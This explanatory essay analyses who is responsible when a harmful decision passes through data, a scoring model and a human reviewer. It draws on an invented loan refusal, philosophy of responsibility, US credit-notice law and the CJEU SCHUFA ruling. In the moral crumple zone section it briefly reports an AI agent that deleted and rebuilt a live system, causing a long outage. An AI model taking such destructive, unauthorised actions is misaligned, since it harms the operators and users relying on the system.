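# Who is responsible when a harmful decision passes through data, an AI model and a human reviewer

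## How a decision passes through data, model and reviewer

Lenders, landlords, employers, insurers, police forces and armies now use computer models to help make many decisions about people. Usually, one organisation collects the data and another, the developer (or vendor), builds a model that turns the data into a score, label or alert. The deployer, for instance a bank, uses that result to decide about a particular person, and often has an employee approve the decision first. This sequence of data source, model, cut-off rule, human reviewer and action is a decision chain. When the chain ends in a harmful mistake, it is hard to say who is responsible, because everyone involved did only part of the work and because "responsible" has several meanings that people easily confuse.

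### One refusal in five steps

In an invented case, Ana Petrov asks a lender for $9,000 to buy a car. She has never missed a payment, but another woman with the same name in the same city has an unpaid debt of $2,300, and the lender rejects the application.

The error starts with a data supplier that sells lenders files on people's debts. The supplier matches debts to people by name and city, and it put the other woman's debt in Petrov's file. It knew that this method sometimes confuses two people. It was unaware of this particular mistake but could have found it by comparing dates of birth. Afterwards it can say that it sells information and doesn't decide who gets a loan.

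The file then goes through a developer's model, which returns a score of 588. Without the debt, the score would have been 655. The developer knew how heavily the model counts unpaid debts and how well its scores had predicted defaults. The developer knew nothing about Petrov and could not tell a true record from a false one, but it could have designed the model to give little weight to debts linked to a person only by a matching name. Its defence is that the score was correct for the data the model received, and that the lender chose how to use the score.

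That choice was a cut-off the lender's risk department had set months earlier, when it decided to refuse everyone scoring below 620. The department knew how many applicants the cut-off would exclude and roughly how much money it would save. It could have ordered a closer look at anyone within 40 points of the cut-off, which would have caught the mistake. The department can point out that it treats all applicants alike and never sees their names.

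A clerk then has to approve every refusal. His screen shows the score, the cut-off and the word "decline", but not the debt. He reviews forty files an hour, or one every 90 seconds. The rules let him send a file back if he gives a written reason, but he has nothing on his screen to base one on. He can say that he followed the procedure, but he is a nominal reviewer, meaning that the rules require his approval and he lacks the time, information or authority to change the result. Even with more time, he might have trusted the score too readily, a tendency that researchers call automation bias.

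Finally, the correspondence team sends a letter, and the refusal takes effect. The team works from a list of codes, and the code on Petrov's file stands for "serious delinquency". The team could have worded the letter more kindly, but it could not have changed the result, and it can say that it only reports decisions made by others.

All five defences are true. The record and the score came early in the chain, and everyone later relied on them. Nobody asked Petrov, who was best placed to correct the record.

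### What "responsible" can mean

Calling the supplier causally responsible means only that its record helped bring about the refusal. Rain can be causally responsible for a flood, but moral responsibility requires more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts share three conditions: the person had some causal control over the outcome, could have known what might follow, and was free to act otherwise. The supplier fairly clearly meets all three, since it chose its matching method and knew that the method made mistakes. The clerk may not meet the last two.

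Legal responsibility depends on who has a duty under a statute, a contract or a court ruling, and that party may not be the one in control. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft. Elish (2019) points out in *Moral Crumple Zones* that this rule has stayed the same for decades while software has taken over most of the flying.

Accountability is the duty to answer for an outcome. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) draws on the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, in which an accountable person has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify their conduct to a forum that can question them, pass judgment and perhaps impose a penalty. The forum might be a regulator, an oversight committee or a journalist. The person who answers need not be the one who made the mistake, so a director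 of the lender could be accountable for a refusal she never saw. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) warns against letting the people who answer for an outcome differ too much from the people who contributed to it. Penalties are less likely to work as incentives if they fall on people who could not reasonably have thought the matter was their responsibility.

### Many hands

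In a large organisation, so many people contribute to a result that it can be difficult, even in principle, to identify who is responsible for it. This is the problem of many hands. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, examined it in government and proposed looking at what each individual caused and what each did willingly. He rejected the two usual approaches, blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy and blaming the organisation collectively, because he thought both distort the idea of responsibility.

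In the later article, Thompson suggests describing the outcome more narrowly. Even if it is impossible to name the person who caused an oil spill, it may be possible to name those who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. In Petrov's case, there are at least five answers to who caused the refusal, but only one to who matched debts to people without comparing dates of birth. Thompson also rejects ignorance as an excuse when a type of mistake is so common that any competent official should expect it. Confusing two people with the same name is surely such a mistake.

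The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996. As Cooper and colleagues recount, she observed that the most visible cause of a mishap is often some distance from the decision behind it. In Petrov's case, the visible causes are a clerk and a letter, but the choices that mattered were the matching method and the cut-off. Nissenbaum named three further barriers to accountability. Developers treat software errors as natural hazards, people blame the computer as if it were a moral actor, and software companies own their products but disclaim liability for them.

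*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes a case in which Air Canada blamed its chatbot for giving a customer wrong advice about bereavement fares. The airline argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal disagreed and awarded the customer C$812.

Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning makes responsibility harder to assign in two ways. First, separate teams may define the task, choose the data, train the model and monitor it, often starting from a general-purpose component that another company trained. Second, because every statistical model makes some errors, a developer can present any particular error as expected. If a skin cancer detector reaches its promised accuracy of 94%, for example, the developer can describe a wrong diagnosis as part of the expected 6%. Cooper and colleagues still consider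 tracing such harms a solvable technical problem.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

In 2004 Matthias went further in *The responsibility gap*, arguing that for some machines no responsible person can be found. He reasoned that an operating manual transfers control of a machine from the manufacturer to the operator by setting out what the machine will do. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down the house, that person is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Neither rule covers a machine that goes on learning after its sale.

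Matthias's example is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and the firm loses money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Nobody had enough control over the machine to be justly held responsible for what it did, and Matthias called such cases the responsibility gap. For a system that diagnoses lung cancer, he considered having a human expert check every output and take responsibility for it. He dismissed the idea, arguing that if experts were available for every machine, nobody would need the machine. Much the same is true of the lender, which bought a score so that it would not have to pay people to study each file.

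Kiener (2025) takes the opposite view, that there is an abundance of responsibility because numerous agents are responsible for the harm. He grants that the best AI systems tend to be hard to control and understand, and that this creates a serious challenge. On his view, the supplier, the developer and the lender may all be at fault in Petrov, and one party's fault would not cancel another's.

Thompson's work on government already contained a reply to this. Even if investigators find every contributor and give each a fair share of blame, the harm may be larger than the sum of what those people did, because the organisation's design caused some of it. Also, when everyone is responsible, as when no one is, nobody is likely to do anything about the problem. Thompson proposes appointing particular people to oversee the organisation's design, so that next time it is clear who failed.

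In a case like Petrov's, Kiener's argument seems stronger than Matthias's. Matthias's gap depends on a machine that rewrites its own rules while in use, but a scoring model can stay unchanged after the developer delivers it. Petrov was refused because of a false record that several people could have caught. Thompson's difficulty remains, since several people are at fault and it is no one's job to correct Petrov's file. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* notes that other philosophers doubt the supposed gaps are more than accidents. In *Responsibility gaps and technology*, Oimann and Tollon (2025) attribute the whole dispute to how people think about responsibility, not to the technology. That seems at least partly right, because someone who thinks blame requires control will find gaps that someone who thinks it requires only a faulty contribution will not.

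### The moral crumple zone

Blame may settle on one person even when many people share the fault. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the human nearest to an automated failure takes the blame despite having had little control, while the technology's reputation is unharmed. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline that blamed the accident mainly on human error. The operators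 had made the accident worse, but others had designed the control room, and the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident.

Not every automated system has a crumple zone. Elish contrasts Three Mile Island with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer for the overdoses. The accidents came to light slowly, and investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the public heard of them. Elish studies public perception, mostly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside, so her work does not prove that a court would assign blame the same way.

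Medsker and Virmani think that companies now build crumple zones into their procedures. A compulsory human review gives a company both a legal defence and a person to blame. They cite an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) at Amazon, which deleted and rebuilt a live system in December 2025, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error", because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani think a review is genuine only if the reviewer can see why the system proposes an action and what data it used, has time to think, and can refuse the action without the system bypassing the refusal. The clerk who approved Petrov's refusal had neither the information nor the time, so his power to send a file back was nearly useless.

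### How much did each step contribute?

People often assume that the more hands there are, the smaller each one's share must be. The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a measure that helps to show when this is true. It builds on the ordinary test for a cause: if this step had gone differently, would the outcome have changed? Sometimes the answer is no only because other contributors would have produced the same outcome anyway. So they count how many other things would have to change first. Let k be the least number of other changes needed before this step makes the difference. The step's degree of responsibility is then

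1/(k + 1)

and anything that is not a cause at all scores 0.

The main example is an election that one candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. No single voter could have changed the result. But if five of them had voted the other way, the count would have been 6 to 5, and one more switch would have reversed it. So k is 5, and each voter scores 1/6. In a 6 to 5 election, k is 0, and each of the six winning voters scores 1.

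Petrov's refusal has a different structure. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, imagines wood so wet that a forest fire needs both a lightning strike and a dropped match. If 1 means that something happened and 0 that it did not, then the fire takes the lower of the two values. The chain works the same way:

refusal = min(record, score, cut-off, approval, letter)

Each of the five steps has the value 1 because each went the way it did. Changing any one of them to 0 is enough to remove the refusal, so k is 0 and every step scores 1/(0 + 1) = 1. The scores do not have to add up to 1, and adding a sixth necessary step would not change the other five scores.

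A score falls when something else would have caused the same outcome. Suppose a second supplier had independently made the same mistake, and either record alone would have pulled Petrov below 620. One record would have to change before the other made the difference, so each supplier would score 1/2. If the second supplier had copied the first, correcting the original would have corrected both, and the first supplier would score 1 again.

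The result depends on how one describes the facts. The lender might say that a supervisor would have approved the refusal if the clerk had not, which in the simplest model cuts the clerk's score to 1/2. Halpern regards this dependence as a strength because it shifts the argument to which model best fits the world. A more serious limitation is that the measure does not rank contributors who were all necessary. The letter scores 1, although the team that sent it had no influence on the decision. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name, and they leave out people's intentions and alternatives. Courts do not simply follow such a formula either. Under one standard American principle, a wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because someone else also caused the injury, while rules of comparative fault divide liability by percentage.

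Chockler and Halpern's second measure, degree of blame, takes account of what a person knew beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but nobody knows which. The man with the live bullets has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10, because that was the chance that his shot would kill. Suppose the clerk believes that one refusal in fifty is based on somebody else's debt. His approval has responsibility 1 for the wrong done to Petrov, and his degree of blame is 1/50. A lawyer might object that blame should depend on what he should have known. By that standard, his blame would be close to 1 if his screen had shown the two dates of birth, but the lender designed the screen, and it didn't show them.

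### What the chain disperses

When every step in a chain is necessary, each is therefore no less a cause of the harm, but the knowledge, control and legal duty that make someone answerable for it are divided among several parties. The supplier knew about its matching errors, the developer knew how much one debt could move a score, and the lender knew how many people fell just under the line, but no one knew all three. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests that commercial confidentiality is the most likely reason such knowledge stays within each company, and adds that some risks arise only when one company's product interacts with another's. Outsiders know even less because, as *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) observes, researchers have done relatively little to document which organisations supply which.

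*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes allocating responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm. Contribution does not distinguish between the parties in Petrov's case, because the harm required all of them. The other three criteria point first to the supplier, which could have compared two dates of birth, and then to the lender's risk department, which decided how closely anyone would check. They give very little reason to hold the clerk responsible first.

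## Credit refusals in the United States and the duty to give reasons

Two federal statutes govern the letter an American lender sends to someone it has refused credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, requires the lender to give its reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, which regulates companies that sell files on people, requires the lender to name the company whose file it used. A refusal that triggers either duty is called an adverse action, a term that also covers some changes for the worse, such as a lower credit limit. The two notices make it fairly clear who made the decision, but they are much less help to someone like Ana Petrov, who needs to know whether the facts behind it were true.

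### What the lender has to explain

Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender has 30 days to notify an applicant of its decision once it has all the information it normally uses. If it refuses credit, it must state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender cannot just say that she did not meet its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. A letter telling Petrov only that she had scored 588 and needed 620 would therefore break the rule.

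The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the regulation, also publishes an official commentary on it. According to its *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must include every principal reason, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. For example, if the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason for a low score, the letter has to mention it. The CFPB does not require a fixed number of reasons, but thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.

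The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had moved too recently. Petrov's letter gave "serious delinquency" as the reason. This would probably satisfy Regulation B even though the debt belonged to another woman, because the rule requires an accurate account of the decision and the model did score a delinquency.

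The reasons must also come from the step at which the applicant failed. If the score alone led to the refusal, the lender must choose reasons from the factors in the score. If the applicant passed the scoring stage and an employee then refused her, the reasons must be factors that the employee reviewed, even if the model had scored the same ones. Some lenders have a grey band of scores that lead to neither approval nor refusal, and an employee decides those cases. If the employee refuses the applicant, the lender must give reasons from both the score and the employee's review.

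The clerk who approved Petrov's refusal reviewed no factors, so the letter could give only the model's reasons. This suggests a rough test for nominal reviewers. If a lender says its employees study borderline cases, but its letters never contain a reason from an employee, the review probably changes very little.

A lender can have another company send the notice. It is not liable for that company's mistakes if it supplied the right information on time and kept reasonable procedures for preventing violations. The exception covers only the notice, and the lender remains responsible for the refusal itself.

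### The agency that did not decide

The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when a refusal depends even partly on a consumer report, which is usually a file or score from a credit bureau. The Act calls the report's supplier a consumer reporting agency. Under the U.S. Code (2022), the lender must give the applicant the agency's name, address and telephone number, along with any credit score it used. The lender must also state that the agency "did not make the decision to take the adverse action" and cannot give the specific reasons for it (FindLaw). The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors in it.

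This required statement settles one argument in Petrov's case. The supplier's defence was that it did not make the decision. The lender must now tell Petrov the same thing, so it cannot claim that the supplier refused her. For most people the statement is both true and useful, because they learn from it whom to challenge about the decision.

US law divides the explanation for a credit refusal between the lender and the credit reporting agency. The lender can say which factors counted, but it may not know whether the applicant's credit record is accurate. If the record is wrong, the agency can correct it, but cannot explain how the lender used it. The lender must still give the reasons for its own decision. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, it does not meet this duty by disclosing that it used a credit report or by listing the key factors that lowered the applicant's credit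 score.

Petrov would have to connect the refusal to the debt herself. She would learn from the letter that a delinquency had counted against her. She could then order her file, find the $2,300 debt and realise that this was the delinquency. If she disputed it and won, she would probably have to apply again, since neither notice rule makes the lender reopen her application. Nobody would have to tell her how the debt got into her file, so she would not know whether to expect the same mistake again.

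### Reasons from a scorecard

Many of the CFPB's rules are easiest to understand using a scorecard, a simple model that awards points for each input and adds them up. Another hypothetical applicant, David Osei, applies to a lender that also refuses everyone who scores below 620. Its scorecard has four inputs. Osei gets 180 points for payment history, 110 for length of credit history, 155 for debt compared with income, and 135 for a fraud score that the lender buys from an outside vendor, for a total of 580.

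To turn those points into reasons, the lender needs something to compare them with. For each input, it can calculate

points lost = average points in a reference group − applicant's points

and list the inputs with the largest losses. The CFPB accepts two reference groups. One consists of applicants who only just passed, and the other of all applicants. A lender can also use any method that gives substantially similar results to either of these.

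| Input | Osei's points | Average, just passed | Points lost | Average, all applicants | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 180 | 185 | 5 | 230 | 50 |
| Length of credit history | 110 | 120 | 10 | 125 | 15 |
| Debt compared with income | 155 | 150 | −5 | 160 | 5 |
| Vendor's fraud score | 135 | 170 | 35 | 175 | 40 |
| Total | 580 | 625 | 45 | 690 | 110 |

Compared with people who barely passed, Osei lost most on the fraud score and then on the length of his credit history. Compared with everyone, he lost most on his payment history and then on the fraud score. The rankings differ because people who barely pass tend to have weak payment histories too, so he loses less on his when compared with them. If the lender gives two reasons, he will hear about his payment history only if the lender compares him with everyone.

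Suppose his letter lists the fraud score and the length of his credit history. The lender need not tell him how many points he lost for each, or why the fraud score was poor. The vendor had linked his telephone number to a fraud committed by the number's previous owner. Without that link, he would have received 180 points for the fraud score instead of 135, which would have raised his total to 580 + 45 = 625 and got him the loan. The lender may not know about the link either, because it bought only the score.

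Whether "fraud score" is a specific enough reason is debatable. Under Regulation B, a lender can't simply tell an applicant that they failed the lender's own credit scoring system, but neither the rule nor the CFPB's commentary on it separately addresses a score bought from a vendor and used as one input. The lender could argue that it has named the factor it scored and need not explain further. Osei could reply that a reason is hardly specific if neither he nor the lender knows what it refers to. His argument seems better, because the lender could otherwise avoid giving real reasons by buying more of its inputs as finished scores.

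The Fair Credit Reporting Act might help Osei find the mistake, but only if the vendor counts as a consumer reporting agency. The lender would then have to name the vendor, and Osei could ask it for his file.

### When explanations disagree

A scorecard assigns points to each input separately. In more complex models, the effect of one input can depend on another, so there may be no single correct way to divide a loss in score among the inputs.

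A credit model might take off 60 points if an applicant has both a short credit history and a recent change of address, but nothing for either one alone. It might also take off 40 points for high debt. An applicant with all three would lose 100 points, and the lender could explain this loss in at least three ways.

The lender could start with the applicant's actual file and remove one problem at a time. Removing either the short history or the change of address raises the score by 60 points, and removing the debt raises it by 40. The lender could instead start with a file that has none of the problems and add each one separately. The debt then lowers the score by 40 points, and the other two don't change it. Or the lender could use the Shapley value, a method named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, which adds the problems in every possible order and averages the reduction from each. The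 short history lowers the score by 60 points when the change of address is already in the file and by 0 when it is not, which averages 30.

| Method | Short history | Change of address | High debt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one problem from the actual file | 60 | 60 | 40 | 160 |
| Add one problem to a clean file | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Shapley value | 30 | 30 | 40 | 100 |

High debt is the least important reason under the first method and the most important under the other two. All three calculations are correct, but they measure different things. An applicant who wants to know what to fix would probably learn most from the first method, while someone who wants the factors' contributions to add up to the total would prefer the Shapley value. A lender that can choose among the methods has some freedom to decide which reasons applicants see. The CFPB's two accepted methods don't resolve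 the problem, since both assume that every factor has its own score.

A lender cannot withhold its reasons for refusing credit because its model is too complicated, since Regulation B has no exception for models the lender does not understand. The CFPB issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 on refusals made with algorithms, but these are guidance on existing law. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, so it applies even if the CFPB withdraws a circular.

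### Earnest and the missing reasons

A Massachusetts settlement describes how a lender's reasons for refusing credit can go wrong. The state's attorney general announced it in July 2025 in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The lender, Earnest Operations, mainly makes and refinances private student loans. The settlement document, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, sets out the allegations. Earnest denies them and settled without admitting anything, so they remain one side's account.

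Earnest's process generally had three stages, and the first two included "knockout rules" that refused people automatically. Until June 30, 2023, one of these rules refused every non-citizen without a green card, which is proof of permanent residence. It refused them before they had submitted a full application and without assessing whether they could repay. The attorney general alleged that this created a risk of discrimination by national origin. Responsibility for such a rule is easy to identify because Earnest wrote and applied it. The refusal notice should also be simple, since the CFPB requires a lender to name the specific factor behind an automatic refusal.

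Earnest's model for refinancing student loans began as a scorecard, with inputs and weights that people chose because they thought these would predict default. Until September 2017, one input was the Cohort Default Rate, a federal figure for the average rate of loan defaults associated with a college. Earnest's models also used school rank and degree type. Because of the default rate, a reliable borrower could lose points if former students of the same college had not repaid their loans. According to the attorney general, Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to be penalised, and Earnest failed to test its models for such effects.

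This failure differs from the one in Petrov's case. The complaint was that Earnest used the government's figures to judge individuals. Nobody alleged that the figures were wrong, and it would be hard to blame the Department of Education for how Earnest used them.

Earnest's human reviewers also had the opposite problem from Petrov's clerk. The company's written policies required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception to the model's recommendation. Until 2018, however, underwriters (the employees who assess applications) could in practice override the model on approvals and interest rates. They had a five-page list of factors but no written policy on how to balance them. An applicant with a job at a top law firm could get better terms than their score justified. A single adjustment could move someone across the approval threshold, and Earnest had no practice of recording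 these decisions. Some applicants with similar finances got different results.

The attorney general alleged that Earnest designed its model for new student loans, at least in part, to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. If so, the underwriters' habits became part of the model's data, and the model could repeat their errors, even though companies usually present human review as a check on a model's errors.

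The notices could also give the wrong reasons. Employees who refused an application by hand chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu left out some of the educational inputs that the models used, and employees who could not find the true reason picked another. Earnest also used a model to generate reasons automatically, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out why the scoring model had refused the application, without any insight into how it had reached its result. This employee was in much the same position as a nominal reviewer, but had to explain a decision instead of approving it. An applicant whose college had lowered their score might receive a letter about something else and spend months trying to fix the wrong problem.

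Earnest agreed to pay the state $2.5 million. It also agreed to stop using school rank and the Cohort Default Rate, drop the green-card rule, use interpretable models and ensure that every reason on every notice can be checked for accuracy. A named chairperson must take responsibility for the team that oversees the models, and a "steward" must take responsibility for the knockout rules. This arrangement closely resembles Thompson's proposal to put particular people in charge of an organisation's design.

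For each application, Earnest must now keep the inputs, the model's prediction and a record of how it used that prediction. It must keep documentation of its decisions for four years. Osei could have used records like these to answer some of his questions, including how many points he lost because of the fraud score. The settlement lets the attorney general request the underlying data, but it doesn't give applicants access.

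### Kistler v. Eightfold

Job applicants have less protection than borrowers because Regulation B covers only credit. However, Colorado will require some notices of adverse outcomes in other fields from 2027, and European law has its own right to an explanation. In January 2026, two California job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, which sells software for assessing job applicants, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and similar California laws.

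Their complaint, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI Inc* (2026), alleges that Eightfold scores applicants from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success" and that employers typically review only the highly ranked ones. Applicants may not know that Eightfold exists, let alone what information it has about them. The software also allegedly labels people with terms such as "team player" or "introvert", according to the law firm Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

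The plaintiffs' argument depends on two definitions in the Act. A consumer reporting agency is a business that, for a fee, regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. A consumer report is a communication from such an agency about matters like a person's character, reputation or personal characteristics, for use in deciding whether the person qualifies for credit, insurance or a job. The plaintiffs say that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency and that its scores are consumer reports. They allege that it collects social media profiles, location data and records of internet activity, and they quote marketing in which Eightfold mentions the profiles of more than a billion people.

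If the plaintiffs are right, Eightfold must obtain certain certifications from employers and let applicants see and dispute their reports. As the law firm Epstein Becker Green points out in *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), the plaintiffs do not need to prove that the scores were biased. The National Law Review puts damages at $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so one violation for each of a million applicants would cost $100 million to $1 billion.

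Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case in April. It argued that the Act does not apply to software that analyses applicants' information for an employer's internal use, the legal news service MLex reported in *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). In July it added that it does not sell reports or compile dossiers from third-party sources, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). On this view, Eightfold is more like a spreadsheet maker than a credit bureau, because its software helps employers sort data they have.

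The source of the data is therefore important. In guidance from 2024, which the complaint quotes, the CFPB said that the developer of a scoring tool could be a reporting agency if it used data from sources other than the employer receiving the score, such as public data or other employers that use the same tool. The Trump administration rescinded the guidance in 2025. Epstein Becker Green observes that the rescission does not change the statute, but it deprives the plaintiffs of an official interpretation in their favour.

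Eightfold says its platform "operates on data intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers". That contradicts the allegation about social media profiles, but it leaves open whether information from one customer helps score another customer's applicants. The judge may not need to settle this yet, because at this stage a court generally assumes the facts alleged in a complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation.

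Eightfold moved the case from state to federal court, where Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on August 4, 2026. She had not ruled by around the start of September, when Epstein Becker Green described the case. Besides the two definitions, she may have to consider an exemption for information about a company's own dealings with a consumer.

If the plaintiffs won, applicants would get a chance to correct the data. An employer that rejected someone because of a low score would also have to name Eightfold and state that Eightfold did not make the decision. That would be an odd account of responsibility if nobody at the employer had opened the application, because the employer's only part in the decision would have been choosing to rely on the score.

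## The SCHUFA ruling: when a credit score is itself the decision

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, held that a credit bureau makes an automated decision about a person just by calculating her score, provided that the lender relies on the score heavily enough. This is nearly the opposite of the American rule that a lender that refuses someone because of a bureau's report must tell her that the bureau did not make the decision.

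### The bureau that only supplied information

The case, C-634/21, concerned a woman identified as OQ. A lender refused her a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German company that predicts whether people will repay. SCHUFA places each person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as others in the group have.

According to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held about her and asked it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It would not reveal the factors or their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that it only sent information to its customers, and that they made the actual decisions.

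Petrov's data supplier and the developer of the model used much the same defence as SCHUFA, which both supplied the data and developed the model. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected it in June 2020, finding no proof that SCHUFA had broken the German rules on scoring. OQ then went to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU how to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

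### How a score became a decision

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In each case, they must be able to give their side, contest the result and have a human intervene. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which OQ wanted from SCHUFA.

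The barristers' chambers Cloisters points out in *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* that the word "solely" in Article 22 has long been a concern. A bank could argue that a clerk's approval is enough to take a refusal outside the article. The CJEU had never interpreted Article 22 before this case, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

The judges avoided the difficulty by examining the score separately from the refusal. They needed to find a decision that was made solely by automated means and had a significant effect. They thought "decision" was broad enough to include a calculated probability, partly because the GDPR's preamble says that a decision "may include a measure". Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The judges considered the effect significant because they accepted the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused applicants with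 low scores in almost all cases.

The CJEU therefore examined whether the bureau's calculation was automated and what effect the score had at the bank. A nominal reviewer, such as a bank clerk who approves the refusal afterwards, cannot make SCHUFA's calculation less automated. The clerk's review counts only if it makes the outcome depend less on the score.

The judges also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic, because it would not have made the decision. The bank might have to explain it, but generally would not have the information. The applicant would then get no explanation from either company, and the judges thought this would encourage companies to circumvent Article 22.

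That argument is persuasive, although it stretches the ordinary meaning of "decision". Petrov's score of 588 led to a refusal only because her lender's cut-off was higher, and a lender with a cut-off of 580 would have accepted her. The ruling does not make the bureau responsible for the cut-off. It also does not excuse the bank, because the judges left open whether the bank's refusal could also be an automated decision.

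The case affected whether SCHUFA could lawfully produce scores, as well as whether it had to explain them. If scoring is an automated decision, Article 22 prohibits it unless one of the exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden court thought only one German provision might authorise it, and that provision covered the *use* of scores without mentioning their production. The CJEU left that court to decide whether the provision was a valid legal basis, and warned that without one SCHUFA would be violating the prohibition.

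The safeguards also do not fit a credit bureau well, because an employee at SCHUFA can remove a false debt and recalculate a score but cannot grant the loan.

### What shows that a bank "draws strongly" on a score

The ruling applies only if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The CJEU set no percentage for this, and the finding that a low score leads to refusal in "almost all cases" came from the Wiesbaden court. In a later dispute, someone will have to prove how the particular lender uses the score.

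A high refusal rate is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose two banks each receive 1,000 applications from people with low scores, 900 of whom earn too little to get the loan whatever their score.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with low scores | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Refused because of low income | 900 | 900 |
| Refused although their income was sufficient | 90 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
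| Total refused | 990 (99%) | 920 (92%) |

Both banks refuse more than nine in ten people with low scores. However, when the score is the only obstacle, Bank A's employees nearly always follow it and refuse 90% of applicants, while Bank B's usually overrule it and refuse 20%. The most useful evidence is therefore how employees decide when the score conflicts with the rest of the file. A court could also ask what employees see on their screens, how long they spend on each file and whether they need permission to overrule the score. Petrov's clerk had 90 seconds and could not see the debt, which would be good evidence of strong reliance on the score.

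But the bank holds all of this evidence. Someone in OQ's position is disputing the bureau's conduct, and neither she nor the bureau would normally know how the bank's employees treat low scores.

Suppose the bank says that an experienced loan officer weighs the score against the applicant's income and job, and a court believes it. The score is then not a decision, because the bank does not draw strongly on it. The refusal is not solely automated either, because a person made it. Neither company therefore owes the applicant an explanation under this part of the GDPR. That may be acceptable if the loan officer used her own judgment. If she did not, the gap that worried the CJEU has reopened, and the applicant has to prove that the loan officer simply followed the score.

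Austria's Supreme Administrative Court considered a similar dispute later in December 2023. The public employment service had a model that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work, and counsellors had the final say on what help each person received. A lower court had ruled for the service, but the Supreme Administrative Court sent the case back because the counsellors' formal authority did not settle how far the estimate determined their decisions. This approach seems right, though it requires examining how each office works in practice.

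Under the CJEU's test, the same score can also be a decision when an agency sells it to one bank and only information when it sells it to another, depending on how heavily each bank relies on it. Boardman and Lölfing's *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* describes the ruling as covering agencies whose scores lenders rely on heavily. An agency cannot tell from its own records which lenders those are, so a cautious one would treat every score as a decision or require its customers to report how they use the scores.

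### How much the bureau must explain

The CJEU addressed what the explanation must contain in case C-203/22, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she was not creditworthy enough.

As the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) recounts, the Austrian data protection authority ordered the credit agency to explain the logic. The agency pleaded trade secrecy and lost in court in October 2019. It gave CK no further information, but Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the court's decision, concluded that the agency had already done enough.

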